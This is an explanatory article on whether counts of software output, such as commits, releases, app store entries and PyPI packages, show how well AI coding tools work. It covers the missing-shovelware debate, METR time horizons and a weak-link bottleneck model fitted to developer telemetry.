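# What software output statistics reveal about how well AI can code

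## How software output is counted and how AI coding tools work

Software output statistics are counts of what programmers produce, such as lines of code, recorded changes, finished programs and apps in a store. Since AI systems began writing code, economists and forecasters have also used these counts as evidence of how well AI can program. They reason that if AI can write good software cheaply, the world should end up with more software. Proponents of the missing-software argument hold that the expected flood of new programs, or of large AI-built systems, has not appeared, and they infer that AI coding ability must be limited. The strength of that inference depends a lot on which count is used, because a program goes through many stages between its first line of code and its first user, and AI tools are used at only some of them.

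### From a line of code to a user

Suppose a company sells a note-taking app, and its customers ask for a way to export their notes as PDFs. The company keeps the app's code in a repository, a project folder that includes the revision history of every file. Many teams host their repositories on GitHub, a Microsoft-owned platform with over 180 million developers and 395 million public repositories, according to *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026). Someone writes a description of the task on GitHub, called an issue, and a developer takes it on.

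The developer first produces lines of code, spread over a few source files. Lines are the smallest unit commonly counted and the easiest to inflate. Two competent programmers can solve the same problem in 50 lines or in 500, and useful work sometimes consists of deleting lines. When some part of the export feature works, the developer records a commit, a single reversible change to one or more files. Each commit carries an identifier, an author, a time and usually a short message. Commits have no standard size, and one may fix a typo while the next adds a thousand lines. Git, the program that keeps this history, can also squash several commits into one, so a team can halve its commit count by changing its habits.

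Commits stay on the developer's own machine until a push uploads them to a shared server such as GitHub. One push can contain one commit or many, so the number of pushes can grow at a different rate from the number of commits.

The developer does this work on a branch, a parallel version of the project where half-finished code cannot break the app. To bring the feature into the main version, the developer opens a pull request, a proposed change submitted for review. Automated tests usually run at this point, which is called continuous integration, and colleagues read the code and ask for corrections. If they accept it, someone merges the branch into the main version. Pull request statistics may cover all those opened or only those merged, and the two totals can differ widely when an AI system opens the pull requests.

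The merged feature still has not reached a customer. To deliver it, the company issues a release, which is a packaged, numbered version of the program. GitHub's *About releases* describes releases as "deployable software iterations" offered to a wider audience, each tied to a marked point in the repository's history. GitHub can count how often people download the files attached to a release. A release may contain one change or hundreds, and most of the developers whom Demirer and colleagues follow create none in a given week. A lot of software never has a release in this sense, because the operators of a website or online service can update it in place without publishing a version number.

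A phone app then goes to a marketplace such as the Apple App Store or Google Play. Code meant for other programmers goes to a package registry, a public catalogue of reusable code, such as PyPI for the language Python or crates.io for Rust. People install the program, and some of them use it. Marketplaces make installations fairly easy to count, but use is harder to measure. Researchers often have to rely on downloads and the number of ratings, which show that someone took an interest at some point but not how many hours they spent using the program.

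The PDF feature adds lines, commits, a pull request and perhaps a release. It doesn't add to the number of new apps, packages or repositories, because it improves an existing product. If the company's repository is private, meaning that only the owner and invited collaborators can see it, the public can see only the updated app. Demirer and colleagues treat the chain as a hierarchy, with lines at the bottom and releases at the top, and formally model how gains at one layer carry over to the next.

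### Three generations of tools

AI coding tools are built on large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and code to predict what comes next. Since 2022, developers have handed over more of their work to these tools.

AI coding tools began as autocomplete. On 21 June 2022, GitHub released Copilot to individual developers for $10 a month, describing it as an AI pair programmer that suggests code in the editor (GitHub, 2022). The model reads the code and comments around the cursor and suggests what comes next, such as the rest of a line or a whole function, and the developer accepts the suggestion or keeps typing. It helps write code but does not help with the later stages of development. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, developers also began asking chatbots to explain errors or write snippets, which they then copied across by hand. Researchers have difficulty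 measuring this use because people also use chatbots for many other purposes, and conversations about code are hard to identify.

Supervised agents appeared in early 2025. The developer describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent searches the code, edits several files, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again. The developer watches, approves changes, and remains responsible for what goes into the project. An early example is Claude Code, which Anthropic launched in February 2025 as a limited research preview. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, the tool can also commit and push code, with the developer "in the loop at every step". Researchers often call these tools "sync" agents because the developer and the agent work at the same time.

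A few months later came autonomous, or "async", agents, which complete a task without live supervision and usually return a pull request. OpenAI launched Codex in this form on 16 May 2025. Each task ran in its own isolated cloud environment, loaded with a copy of the user's repository, and several could run in parallel. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025), a task typically took between 1 and 30 minutes, and users still had to review all the code by hand before integrating it. On 19 May, GitHub (2025) put its own agent into public preview. A developer could assign it an issue, and it would work in the background and request a review when it finished. All paying Copilot subscribers had access by late September, according to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent is now generally available* (2025).

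Roughly speaking, autocomplete helps the developer of the note-taking app write the export feature faster. A supervised agent writes the feature while the developer watches, and an autonomous agent delivers a finished proposal that the developer must review. In Demirer and colleagues' classification, none of these tools takes over the release.

These categories overlap. Claude Code and Codex can each work with or without close supervision, depending on how large a task the developer assigns and how closely they watch. Developers also tend to keep their old tools when they add new ones, so someone with an autonomous agent usually has a supervised one and autocomplete as well. Still, the age of a study's data matters, because data from 2022 or 2023 can only describe autocomplete and chatbots, even if the study was published recently.

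### Ability, speed, output and use

People arguing about AI and software often confuse four quantities: what a model can do, how much faster a person works with it, how much software appears, and how much of that software people use. Each can change without the next one changing.

Forecasters often express the first of these, ability, as a time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. The measure comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that tests AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, paid skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks and took the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. One task, converting data from one format to another by working out the rules from examples, took people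 56 minutes; another, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, is rated at eight hours. The researchers then ran AI agents on the same tasks several times each and fitted a curve to the results:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the agent succeeds, $t$ is the time a human takes to do the task, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, and zero into one half. When $t = h$, the bracket is zero and $p$ is 50 percent, so $h$ is the time horizon.

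METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, a horizon of around 2 hours 17 minutes. The horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. It does not measure how long GPT-5 can work alone, and agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do. The chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, the GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

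The measure has several limits. The human times are those of someone new to the project, such as a freelance contractor, and a developer who knows the code may need much less time. The tasks are self-contained and easy to verify, meaning that a machine can score the results automatically, for example with a test suite, while much real work is messier. Equal multiples of task length are not equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculates that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The tasks are also becoming too easy to measure the best models well. METR enlarged its original task set, but in May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable even on the larger set. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and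 colleagues, 2026), describes capabilities as getting harder to measure.

A long time horizon does not translate directly into faster work. Suppose an agent writes the PDF export in 10 minutes and the developer then spends an hour reading and correcting it. If the developer could have written the feature alone in 90 minutes, the saving is 20 minutes, or 30 if they did something else while the agent ran. A better model might or might not shorten the hour of checking. A METR note (2026) by a co-author of the time-horizon paper says that estimating a speed-up from a horizon requires measuring how long people spend prompting, waiting, checking output and writing code themselves. It adds that some jobs are worth automating only at success rates of 98 percent or more, whereas the usual horizon describes a 50 percent success rate.

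Faster work does not necessarily produce more software, because a team may use the time it saves to tidy old code or finish work earlier. The number of apps can also rise without any existing programmer becoming faster, if people who are not developers start making apps with tools such as Replit and Lovable, which are intended mainly for them. Counts of new software also don't measure use. A new app may have no users, and an update to a popular app can reach millions of people without adding to those counts.

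### The kinds of evidence

The missing-software argument starts from output and draws a conclusion about ability, and evidence on either can come from several places along the chain.

Demonstration builds are the most direct evidence of AI coding ability. Someone has AI agents write a large program, often with a generous budget, and publishes the result or an account of it. Such a build shows that agents can get from lines of code to a working program at least once, but it doesn't show how often they would succeed or whether anyone would want the program.

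Public counts cover repositories, pushes, packages or apps. They track software from the push onward, and marketplaces or registries that publish downloads or ratings also give a partial view of use. They leave out private repositories and the internal software that companies write for themselves. They also reflect the use of some AI tools better than others, because autonomous agents often leave a visible mark, such as the "codex/" at the start of branch names that Codex creates, while code that a person wrote with autocomplete looks like any other code.

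Randomized trials measure speed. Researchers randomly choose which developers may use AI, or for which of their tasks, and then compare how long the work takes or how much of it people finish. A trial usually observes only the stage between receiving a task and completing the code for it.

Telemetry, automatically recorded data on how people use tools and what they produce, covers far more people than a trial can. It mostly consists of data on commits and pull requests, the middle of the chain, though some datasets extend to releases. Since nobody assigned the tools at random, analysts often run an event study, which compares the change in people's output after they adopt a tool with the change among similar people who have not adopted it. The main worry is a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the people or tasks measured differ systematically from those left out. For instance,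 developers may try a new agent just as they start a busy project, when their output would have risen anyway.

Companies also often announce the share of new code that they attribute to AI. They may count characters, lines, functions, commits or pull requests, and the figure describes who or what produced the code at that stage, before any release or use. The share also doesn't show whether total output has grown. A team that used to write 1,000 lines a week and now has AI write 90 percent of its code may still be producing 1,000 lines a week, or it may be producing 10,000.

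## The case that missing software shows weak AI

The most quoted version of the missing-software argument comes from Judge (2025), *Where's the Shovelware?*. Mike Judge, a software developer with more than 25 years of experience, reasoned that if so many developers were so productive with AI, app and game stores should be overflowing with shovelware, which is software that people produce in bulk with little care for quality. Steam, the big online store for PC games, should have "10,000 Tetris clones". This is a low bar, because anyone with a tool that makes coding much faster should be able to produce some low-quality software.

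Judge was annoyed by productivity claims from surveys and vendors. In the survey figures he attacked, 78 percent of developers said AI made them more productive, and 14 percent reported a tenfold improvement. The makers of Cursor, an AI code editor, advertised extraordinary productivity, and Google put its own gain at 25 percent. Judge objected that managers were acting on such numbers by hiring fewer developers, paying them less and shortening deadlines.

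He had liked the tools until the summer of 2025, when he read about a METR trial in which participants thought AI had sped them up by 20 percent, although it had slowed them down by 19 percent. A week earlier he had told someone that AI made him about 25 percent faster, and now he wondered whether he was fooling himself too.

So Judge ran a six-week test. For each task, he estimated how long it would take to code by hand, then flipped a coin. On heads he used AI, and on tails he coded by hand. He timed each task and compared the result with his estimate. Because he made the estimate before flipping the coin, a habit of guessing too low would distort both sets of tasks about equally.

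With AI, Judge was slower by a median of 21 percent, but the difference was not statistically significant, so it could easily have been due to chance. He estimated that he would need another four months of data to learn even whether AI was speeding him up or slowing him down. His one firm conclusion was that AI was not doubling his speed, because an effect that large would already have shown up. That seems fair, although the test covers only the tools of mid-2025 and a single developer who always knew which method he was using.

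Judge then put together charts of new software releases around the world. Given how widely developers had adopted AI, he expected readers to imagine a steep upward curve. The lines were "flat at best" and didn't show when AI-assisted coding took off. He concluded, "Nobody is shipping more than before."

### The argument in steps

The reasoning comes down to four premises:

1. AI makes software much cheaper to build.
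2. When software gets much cheaper to build, people build much more of it.
3. If people built much more software, public counts would rise sharply.
4. Public counts have not risen sharply.

These four premises can't all be true. Judge accepts premises 2 to 4 and rejects the first, the vendors' claim that AI makes building software much cheaper. Anyone who accepts that claim has to deny that people want more software, that the additional software would be visible, or that it is missing.

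Judge was mainly arguing about productivity. Inferring weak AI from that argument requires a further assumption, that an AI able to code well would make software easy to build. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of large language models, had made that connection in 2024. He borrowed an image from the baseball statistician Bill James, who said that if an elephant has walked through the snow, we should be able to see its tracks. Marcus argued that a tenfold gain in programming productivity should likewise leave evidence, though he looked for it in productivity studies rather than in counts of released software. One study of 800 programmers had found little improvement and more bugs, and another had found a gain of 26 percent for junior developers and only marginal gains for senior ones. He read these as signs of a modest improvement and argued that a tenfold gain requires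 "deep conceptual understanding", which he said generative AI lacks.

The studies support the modest gain better than they support the explanation. An AI might understand code well and still save its users little time if writing code is a small part of their work. An April 2026 essay, *Let's talk about LLMs*, makes a related point using a distinction from the computer scientist Fred Brooks. Accidental difficulty comes from the tools and languages that programmers happen to use, and essential difficulty comes from the problem that the program has to solve. Suppose a fraction $a$ of a programmer's time goes on accidental difficulty, and a new tool removes all of it and nothing else. Productivity then rises by a factor of

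$$\frac{1}{1-a}$$

A tenfold gain is possible only if $a$ is at least 0.9, and even a doubling requires $a$ to be at least 0.5. In many mature areas of programming, the essay's author would be surprised if a doubling were still possible. If that is right, premise 1 could be false however good AI became at the accidental part. But this limit applies only to an AI that does none of the essential part, which is working out what a program should do and how to structure it. A lasting absence of large gains would therefore still be some evidence that AI can't do that part of the job.

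*So where are all the AI apps?* (Gallagher and Dimmendaal, 2026) states an easily overlooked premise of its question, that "the world wants more software". A reader who thinks people already have about as many apps as they want can accept that AI makes software cheap to build and still not expect a surge in new apps. Gallagher and Dimmendaal work at Answer.AI, a company that builds AI tools. The first version of their post, published on 3 March and replaced nine days later, did not include the sentence about demand.

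Other readers doubted that a flood would be visible. On the Linux news site LWN, Paf (2025) pointed out in *We should be seeing 10,000 Tetris clones on Steam* that there was already a lot of low-quality software and asked whether anyone would notice more. This objection is stronger against casual impressions than against Judge's charts. A shopper may not notice the difference between 10,000 bad games and 15,000, but a count of releases would show a 50% increase.

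### Searls's reply, and what Judge had right

Premise 4, that the software is missing, drew the most damaging reply. Within a week, Justin Searls, also a software developer, responded in *I've got your shovelware right here* (Searls, 2025) that much of Judge's data stopped around March and April 2025, just when, in his view, AI coding tools became useful. The dates largely support him. Supervised agents had only just arrived that spring and autonomous ones had yet to appear, so charts that end in April mostly show the effects of autocomplete and chatbots. Adoption was also uneven. One manager had told Searls about a team with an unlimited budget for Anthropic's models, and none of its developers had used the account in August.

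Searls also argued that a shovelware boom has no bearing on whether skilled developers gain from AI, because a single project finished faster than its developer could have managed alone would prove that such gains exist. He gave the example of a small program that he built in about a day and tidied up the next, spending perhaps three hours at the computer altogether. He estimated that it would have taken weeks by hand, and said he wouldn't have bothered. Judge had learned to distrust such estimates, but the gap between three hours and several weeks leaves a lot of room for error.

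One such case refutes "nobody is shipping more than before", but it doesn't establish the claims Judge was attacking, which were about developers in general. Searls agreed with Judge that vendors' statistics were inflated. He suspected that developers with Copilot switched on often accept a suggestion without reading it and then delete most of it, and the vendor still records an acceptance.

Some simple arithmetic shows how far flat charts could count against the survey figures. Suppose the 14 percent of developers who reported a tenfold gain had previously been average, and that everyone else gained nothing. Total output would be

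$$0.14 \times 10 + 0.86 = 2.26$$

times its old level. Even if public counts rose by only a tenth as much as total output, they would go up by about 13 percent. Now suppose instead that half of all developers became 25 percent faster, which was Judge's original guess about himself. Total output would rise by 12.5 percent, and a tenth of that is just over 1 percent, too little to pick out on any chart. Flat lines are good evidence against widespread tenfold gains and almost no evidence against modest ones.

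Judge was also right that software output had not surged by the time his data ended. The Decoder's *Vibe coding may be behind a 60 percent spike* reports that the number of new iOS apps had been essentially flat for three years before it grew by 24 percent in 2025. His mistake was using his charts to judge the tools that developers had in September.

### A closer look at Python packages

Six months later, Gallagher and Dimmendaal tested premise 4 more carefully using the Python registry PyPI. Roughly 5,000 to 15,000 new packages had been appearing each month, with no visible change after ChatGPT's release. A few spikes came from spam and malware.

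Anyone can upload an empty package, so they also looked at software that people use. They took the 15,000 packages with the most downloads in December 2025, grouped them by the year in which they first appeared, and counted how many releases the median package had in its first 12 months. The median rose from 6 for packages from 2014 to 10 by 2019, before modern AI coding tools existed, and to 13 for packages that appeared after ChatGPT. They thought that the spread of automated testing and release tools might explain the rise just as well as AI.

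In the more popular half of the sample, however, packages about AI, such as libraries for working with language models, had 21 to 26 releases in their first year after ChatGPT appeared. Other packages in that half stayed at around 10.

Gallagher and Dimmendaal considered two explanations. The first is that people who build AI tools may be better at using them, but then less popular AI packages should have sped up about as much, and they didn't. The second is that investors have put a lot of money into AI, and developers with more funding can work more hours whether or not each hour has become more productive. The makeup of the sample fits the second explanation, with 1,211 non-AI and 185 AI packages from 2021 and 727 non-AI and 423 AI packages from 2024. The researchers could not tell which effect was larger.

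Gallagher and Dimmendaal's numbers depend heavily on method. The first version of their post used only the top 1,500 packages and reported about 55 releases a year for new AI packages in 2023. The revised figure is 20. The earlier method scaled a package's first calendar year up to a full year, so a package that appeared in November and had five releases by New Year would count as having 30 a year. The revision counts a complete 12 months for each package. The sample also changed, so the new counting method may not explain the whole drop, but the contrast between AI packages and the rest appears in both versions.

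The authors concluded that developers as a whole were not 10 or 100 times as productive, though the first version of their post said that AI tools had made them more productive at Answer.AI. They said the biggest gains went to people with solid engineering skills. In April 2026 they added a note saying that more than 25,000 new packages had appeared in March, nearly double the figure for March 2025.

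### From small apps to large systems

This argument has two versions, which differ in what kind of software is supposed to be missing. In the volume version, the lack of a flood of small apps suggests that AI doesn't make even simple programs much cheaper to produce. In the strong version, the lack of large, complex and successful systems built by AI would suggest that AI can't carry a big project through, though it could still be very good at small ones.

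Most of Judge's post concerns Tetris clones, but Judge also demanded "objective proof" that AI was helping people with "actually shipping things on the large".

The argument from low software volume weakened quickly in 2026. In *The shovelware cometh*, Santo (2026) writes that he had found Judge's question compelling but not quite convincing the previous September. By February he thought the flood of new software was starting. Another blogger, Pete Goldsmith, had counted the posts in which Hacker News users show off things they have made, and the monthly number had more than doubled in a year. By the middle of the year, the complaint was about too much software rather than too little. MacStories' *App Store Chaos* describes a supply of new apps far beyond demand, with downloads barely growing and many of the apps mediocre.

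Doubters could still ask for something better than more to-do lists and other mediocre apps. In the April 2026 Hacker News post *Where are all the disruptive software that AI promised?*, the user p-o recalled the promise that AI would let small teams work ten times as fast, but p-o was still using the same programs as before.

The two questions come mostly from different people, and Judge had raised the matter of large projects before the surge in app releases, though the change of question can look like moving the goalposts. The strong version also needs its own evidence, because charts of app releases, flat or rising, reveal very little about whether AI can build a database or an operating system. Someone who relied on flat charts in 2025 can't be equally confident about large systems on that basis.

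A single clear example would refute the strong version, whereas the volume version concerns totals. In other respects, the strong version is harder to test. Success depends on marketing, timing and luck as well as good code, and a large program can take years to win users even with excellent code. Companies also don't usually announce how much of a product AI wrote. Unless doubters say beforehand how large and successful a system has to be, they can dismiss each new example as too small.

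## The case that human bottlenecks hold back real gains

AI may code very well even though the expected flood of software hasn't appeared. On this view, AI has made code quick to write, but people still have to decide what a program should do, check the code and choose when to release it, and those jobs take about as long as before. Its supporters agree with Judge that AI has not made software much cheaper to build, but they don't conclude that AI codes poorly.

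Dubach's *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved* cites an analysis by the consultancy Bain in which writing and testing code takes up roughly 25 to 35 percent of software development. If AI did that share instantly and the rest took as long as before, a team could finish only 1.3 to 1.5 times as much. At Google, according to *Beyond Code Generation* (2026), a developer spends about 60 minutes of active work getting their own change through review, and writing the change faster doesn't shorten that hour. Extra code can also overwhelm reviewers, as the title of *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) suggests.

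Demirer and colleagues make this case most fully in a May 2026 paper that combines a formal model of software production with data on more than 100,000 developers.

### Weak links

The model adapts an idea that economists use for whole economies. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) treats production as a set of tasks that all depend on each other, and traces this idea to work by Michael Kremer in 1993 and Charles Jones in 2011. If every task but one had infinite output, total output would equal the output of the remaining task, the weak link. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) uses computing as an example. A desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive, because someone still has to decide what to compute.

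How much a weak link limits output depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. When it is above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. When it is below 1, a shortage of either input holds back output. A bakery with ten times the flour but the same number of ovens, for example, can't bake ten times the bread.

Demirer and colleagues apply this to a single product, dividing the work into six stages: lines, files, commits, pull requests, projects and releases. At each stage after the first, somebody has to work to combine many small pieces into a larger one.

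### How a gain shrinks from one stage to the next

In the model, each stage combines the output of the stage below with the effort that people put in at that stage:

$$y_s=\left[\alpha\,y_{s-1}^{\rho}+(1-\alpha)\,e_s^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho},\qquad \rho=\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

$y_s$ is the output of stage $s$, $y_{s-1}$ is the output of the stage below, and $e_s$ is the effort at stage $s$, including any help from AI. The weight $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much the lower stage's output counts. $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution between that output and the effort. The exponent $\rho$ is another way of expressing $\sigma$ and is negative whenever $\sigma$ is below 1.

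Now suppose AI multiplies the output of the lower stage by $A$, while people at stage $s$ work exactly as much as before. Replacing $y_{s-1}$ with $A\,y_{s-1}$ and dividing the new output by the old gives the gain that passes through:

$$\frac{y_s^{\text{new}}}{y_s}=\left[\theta A^{\rho}+(1-\theta)\right]^{1/\rho},\qquad \theta=\frac{\alpha\,y_{s-1}^{\rho}}{\alpha\,y_{s-1}^{\rho}+(1-\alpha)\,e_s^{\rho}}$$

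The parameter $\theta$ measures how heavily a stage relies on the one below it. If the lower stage's output rises by 1 percent, this stage's output rises by about $\theta$ percent.

If $\sigma=0.25$ and $\theta=0.5$, then $\rho=-3$. When AI doubles lower-stage output, $A^{\rho}=2^{-3}=0.125$, the bracket is $0.5\times0.125+0.5=0.5625$, and $0.5625^{-1/3}=1.21$, so upper-stage output rises by only 21 percent. When AI multiplies lower-stage output by ten, the result is 1.26. Even if lower-stage output became infinite, $A^{\rho}$ would fall to zero and the result would be $0.5^{-1/3}$, which is also 1.26 to two decimal places. Someone who saw only upper-stage output might therefore be able to tell a doubling from a tenfold gain, but could not tell a tenfold gain from an infinite one.

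The cap depends heavily on $\sigma$. For $\theta=0.5$, an infinite gain can yield at most a factor of 1.26 when $\sigma$ is 0.25, 2 when it is 0.5, and 8 when it is 0.75. There is no cap when $\sigma$ is 1 or above. When $\sigma$ is 0.5, the limit is $1/(1-\theta)$, the same form as the limit that follows from Brooks's distinction between accidental and essential difficulty.

Demirer and colleagues fitted the two parameters to their data on autocomplete and got $\sigma\approx0.25$ and $\theta\approx0.75$. With these values, a single stage can pass on a gain of at most 59 percent, and a gain in lines of code must go through five more stages before it shows up in releases. Applying the formula five times gives an increase in releases of about 9.1 percent for a tool that multiplies lines of code by 3.3, as autocomplete did in their data, and about 9.5 percent for a tool that produces unlimited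 code.

If that is right, release counts contain almost no information about how well AI writes code. But this result holds only for a tool that just writes code. If a tool also prepares commits and pull requests, its gains have fewer stages to pass through before release. In the model, supervised agents write lines and files and help people with commits and pull requests, while autonomous agents produce everything up to the pull request. Rising releases would therefore be a sign that AI had taken on more of the job.

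### What happened after developers adopted the tools

To measure this chain, the researchers needed to know when each developer first used AI. They dated autocomplete use by GitHub Copilot subscriptions from 2022, when the product offered only autocomplete. They dated agent use by combining Microsoft's internal telemetry with public traces from 2025, such as the instruction file that Claude Code reads at the start of a session.

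They then paired each adopter with a developer who never visibly adopted any of the tools, had opened a pull request on the same calendar date one year earlier, and had made a similar number of commits in the preceding 11 weeks. They divided each person's weekly output by that person's average before adoption and compared the changes. The headline figures cover weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, because people experiment heavily at first. In the first week with an agent, commits rose by 259 percent.

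| Weekly output per developer | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | All three added, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3x |
| Files touched | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9x |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8x |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5x |
| Repositories worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5x |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | no estimate | 1.3x |

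The last column adds the percentage gains, so increases of 36, 109 and 34 percent make 2.8 times as many commits. No single group of developers went from using none of the tools to using all three, and the autocomplete figures come from different people, three years earlier. Adding could understate the total because developers who adopted agents in 2025 had often used autocomplete already, so their 109 percent gain was on top of a higher starting point. It could also overstate the total if the later tools partly replace what the earlier ones did.

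Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, found signs of such an overlap. They compared open-source repositories that had begun accepting pull requests from agents with similar repositories that had not. Where agents were the first visible AI tool, commits rose by 36 percent and lines added by 77 percent. Where developers had already been using AI code editors, commits rose by 3 percent and lines added fell by 6 percent. The second group had only 117 repositories, and the effect on commits could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of about 14 percent to a rise of about 23 percent. Still, the result is a reason to treat 17.3x and 2.8x as calculations rather than observed gains, and to rely more on the separate columns.

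The release figures also vary a lot between products. For supervised use, releases rose by 29 percent among Claude Code adopters, 1 percent among users of GitHub's supervised agent and less than 1 percent among Codex users. Releases rose by 38 percent among people who adopted GitHub's autonomous agent. The pooled increase of 20 percent is a poor estimate for any of these groups, and the researchers can't tell whether the variation comes from the products or from the people who choose them.

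Commits did respond to better AI models. Among people who took up Claude Code within three weeks of its launch, its effect on commits fell and levelled off during the summer of 2025, then rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late November. Autocomplete users in 2022, whose underlying AI model didn't change, showed no such rise. Measures close to the coding itself, such as commits, therefore seem to track AI ability in a way that, under the bottleneck model, software releases can't.

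### Were the adopters already speeding up?

Matching on commits doesn't remove every selection effect. Before adopting, the median Claude Code user in the sample changed 1,618 lines a week, compared with 468 for the matched controls. Adopters and controls followed similar trends in the 11 weeks before adoption, but some people may have installed an agent just as a busy period began.

So the researchers ran the same analysis on two tools without AI. GitHub Pro is a paid subscription with extra features, and Docker packages software so it runs the same on any machine. Commits jumped after people adopted either tool, then dropped back. By weeks 21 to 30 they were 14 percent higher for GitHub Pro, an estimate too imprecise to distinguish from zero, and 23 percent higher for Docker. Docker may help people work, so 23 percent is a generous estimate of the distortion. Subtracting it from the supervised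 agents' 109 percent leaves 86 percent, so the effect on commits looks real.

The same subtraction shrinks the gains in releases much more, because releases rose by 12 percent after Docker adoption. It leaves a gain of about 8 percent for supervised agents, with a standard error of about 5 points, and none for autocomplete. Docker makes software easier to ship, so 12 percent probably overstates the distortion for releases as well. Even so, the study doesn't settle whether agents raised releases by 20 percent or by much less.

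The controls come from a year earlier because many developers who seemed not to use AI in 2025 were probably using it privately, and comparing adopters with them would have hidden part of the effect. The shift also balances holidays and other seasonal patterns. Gradual year-to-year growth on GitHub mostly cancels out too, since the researchers measure everyone against their own earlier output. But an acceleration within 2025 that had nothing to do with the tool a person adopted would not cancel out. If better chatbots were speeding up developers in general that autumn, for example, the estimate would include that speedup in the agents' effect.

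The estimates for autonomous agents have no control group. An agent makes no commits before anyone uses it, so the researchers count everything it produces afterwards as a gain. If an agent writes a change that the developer would otherwise have written, the developer's own commits should fall, but the researchers count those under supervised agents. It is therefore safer to read the estimates for autonomous and supervised agents together.

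### Lines, commits and releases as measures

Lines of code are a poor measure here. The count adds insertions and deletions, so a rewritten line counts twice, and agents tend to write long-winded code. Docker adopters changed 183 percent more lines, far more than any plausible increase in their useful work.

Commits are a more reliable measure. An agent might commit more often than a person would, but Demirer and colleagues found that the average number of lines per commit did not fall after adoption, so developers don't appear to have split the same work into smaller commits. The researchers also excluded the automatic planning commits that GitHub's autonomous agent makes before it starts work.

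A larger caveat is that the study averages each person's percentage change, which gives a developer who rarely codes as much weight as one who codes all day. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another goes from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55 percent, but their combined output rises only 11 percent. The real data follow a similar pattern. The researchers split supervised-agent adopters into ten groups by their earlier output on each measure. In the most active tenth, commits rose 12 percent, while lines changed fell 3 percent and releases fell 1 percent. In the least active tenth, lines changed rose about 13,000 percent. Public totals depend mainly on the people who produce the most, so they should rise by much less than the table suggests. Those people had no surge in code that human bottlenecks could have held back.

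For each developer and week, the release measure counts the projects the developer had worked on in the past 12 weeks that put out at least one release that week. The measure doesn't change when a project goes from one release a week to five. It does rise when a developer starts contributing to more projects, even if none of them releases more often, and supervised agents raised the number of repositories people worked on by 26 percent.

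The measure also leaves out anyone who had no releases in the weeks before adoption, since there is no earlier average to divide by. About 14,000 of the 121,000 adopters in the agent samples remain. The excluded adopters include people who used AI to release their first program, who are the most likely to produce shovelware. The missing estimate for autonomous agents may matter less, because many of the people counted in the figure for supervised agents also used autonomous ones, and a release can't be split between the two.

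### Bottlenecks or low-value code

The weak-link model predicts the fall-off from lines to releases, but low-value code would also produce one. Suppose the developer of the note-taking app asks an agent to add 2,000 lines of tests and reorganize some code that already worked. The project gains lines, files, a few commits and a pull request, and customers get the same app as before. The work wasn't held up in review. It had little effect on the product, and the developer had it done because it took almost no effort.

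Agarwal and colleagues found some support for this. After repositories adopted agents, warnings from automated code checkers rose by about 18 percent, and a standard measure of how hard code is to follow rose by about 39 percent, whether or not the project had used AI editors before. *Beyond Code Generation* cites a study of 6,000 agent sessions in which only 44 percent of the agents' code ended up in the users' commits. The discarded code never reached the line counts in the table, so it can't directly explain the fall-off, but it shows that people generate a lot of code they don't keep.

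Releases might also have grown larger. A team that publishes on the first of every month publishes 12 times a year whether each version contains five changes or fifty. If releases did grow, the 1.3x figure understates the gain, and neither a bottleneck nor bad code is responsible.

Docker's results cast further doubt on the fitted elasticity of 0.25, which was estimated from autocomplete alone, because Docker's gains fall off in much the same way. Given Docker's 183 percent rise in lines of code, the model with the autocomplete parameters predicts gains of 52, 29, 19, 13 and 9 percent at the next five stages. The measured gains were 68, 23, 22, 4 and 12 percent, a decent fit for a tool that doesn't write code. A defender of the model could say that a busy spell runs into the same human limits whatever caused it. Alternatively, lines of code may always vary more than releases do, in which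 case the curve is weak evidence about reviewers. Some people who adopted Docker in 2025 may also have been using AI, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

The agents offer better evidence for bottlenecks. If supervised agents only wrote lines of code, the model would predict about 9 percent more releases, but the measured increase was 20 percent. The gains in files, commits and pull requests were about three times as large as predicted. This should happen if agents also help with later stages and ease the bottleneck there, although better code would have a similar effect. A cleaner test, which the study doesn't include, would speed up the later stages directly. Adding reviewers or automated review should raise releases a lot if good changes are stuck in a queue, and hardly at all if most of the extra code isn't worth shipping.

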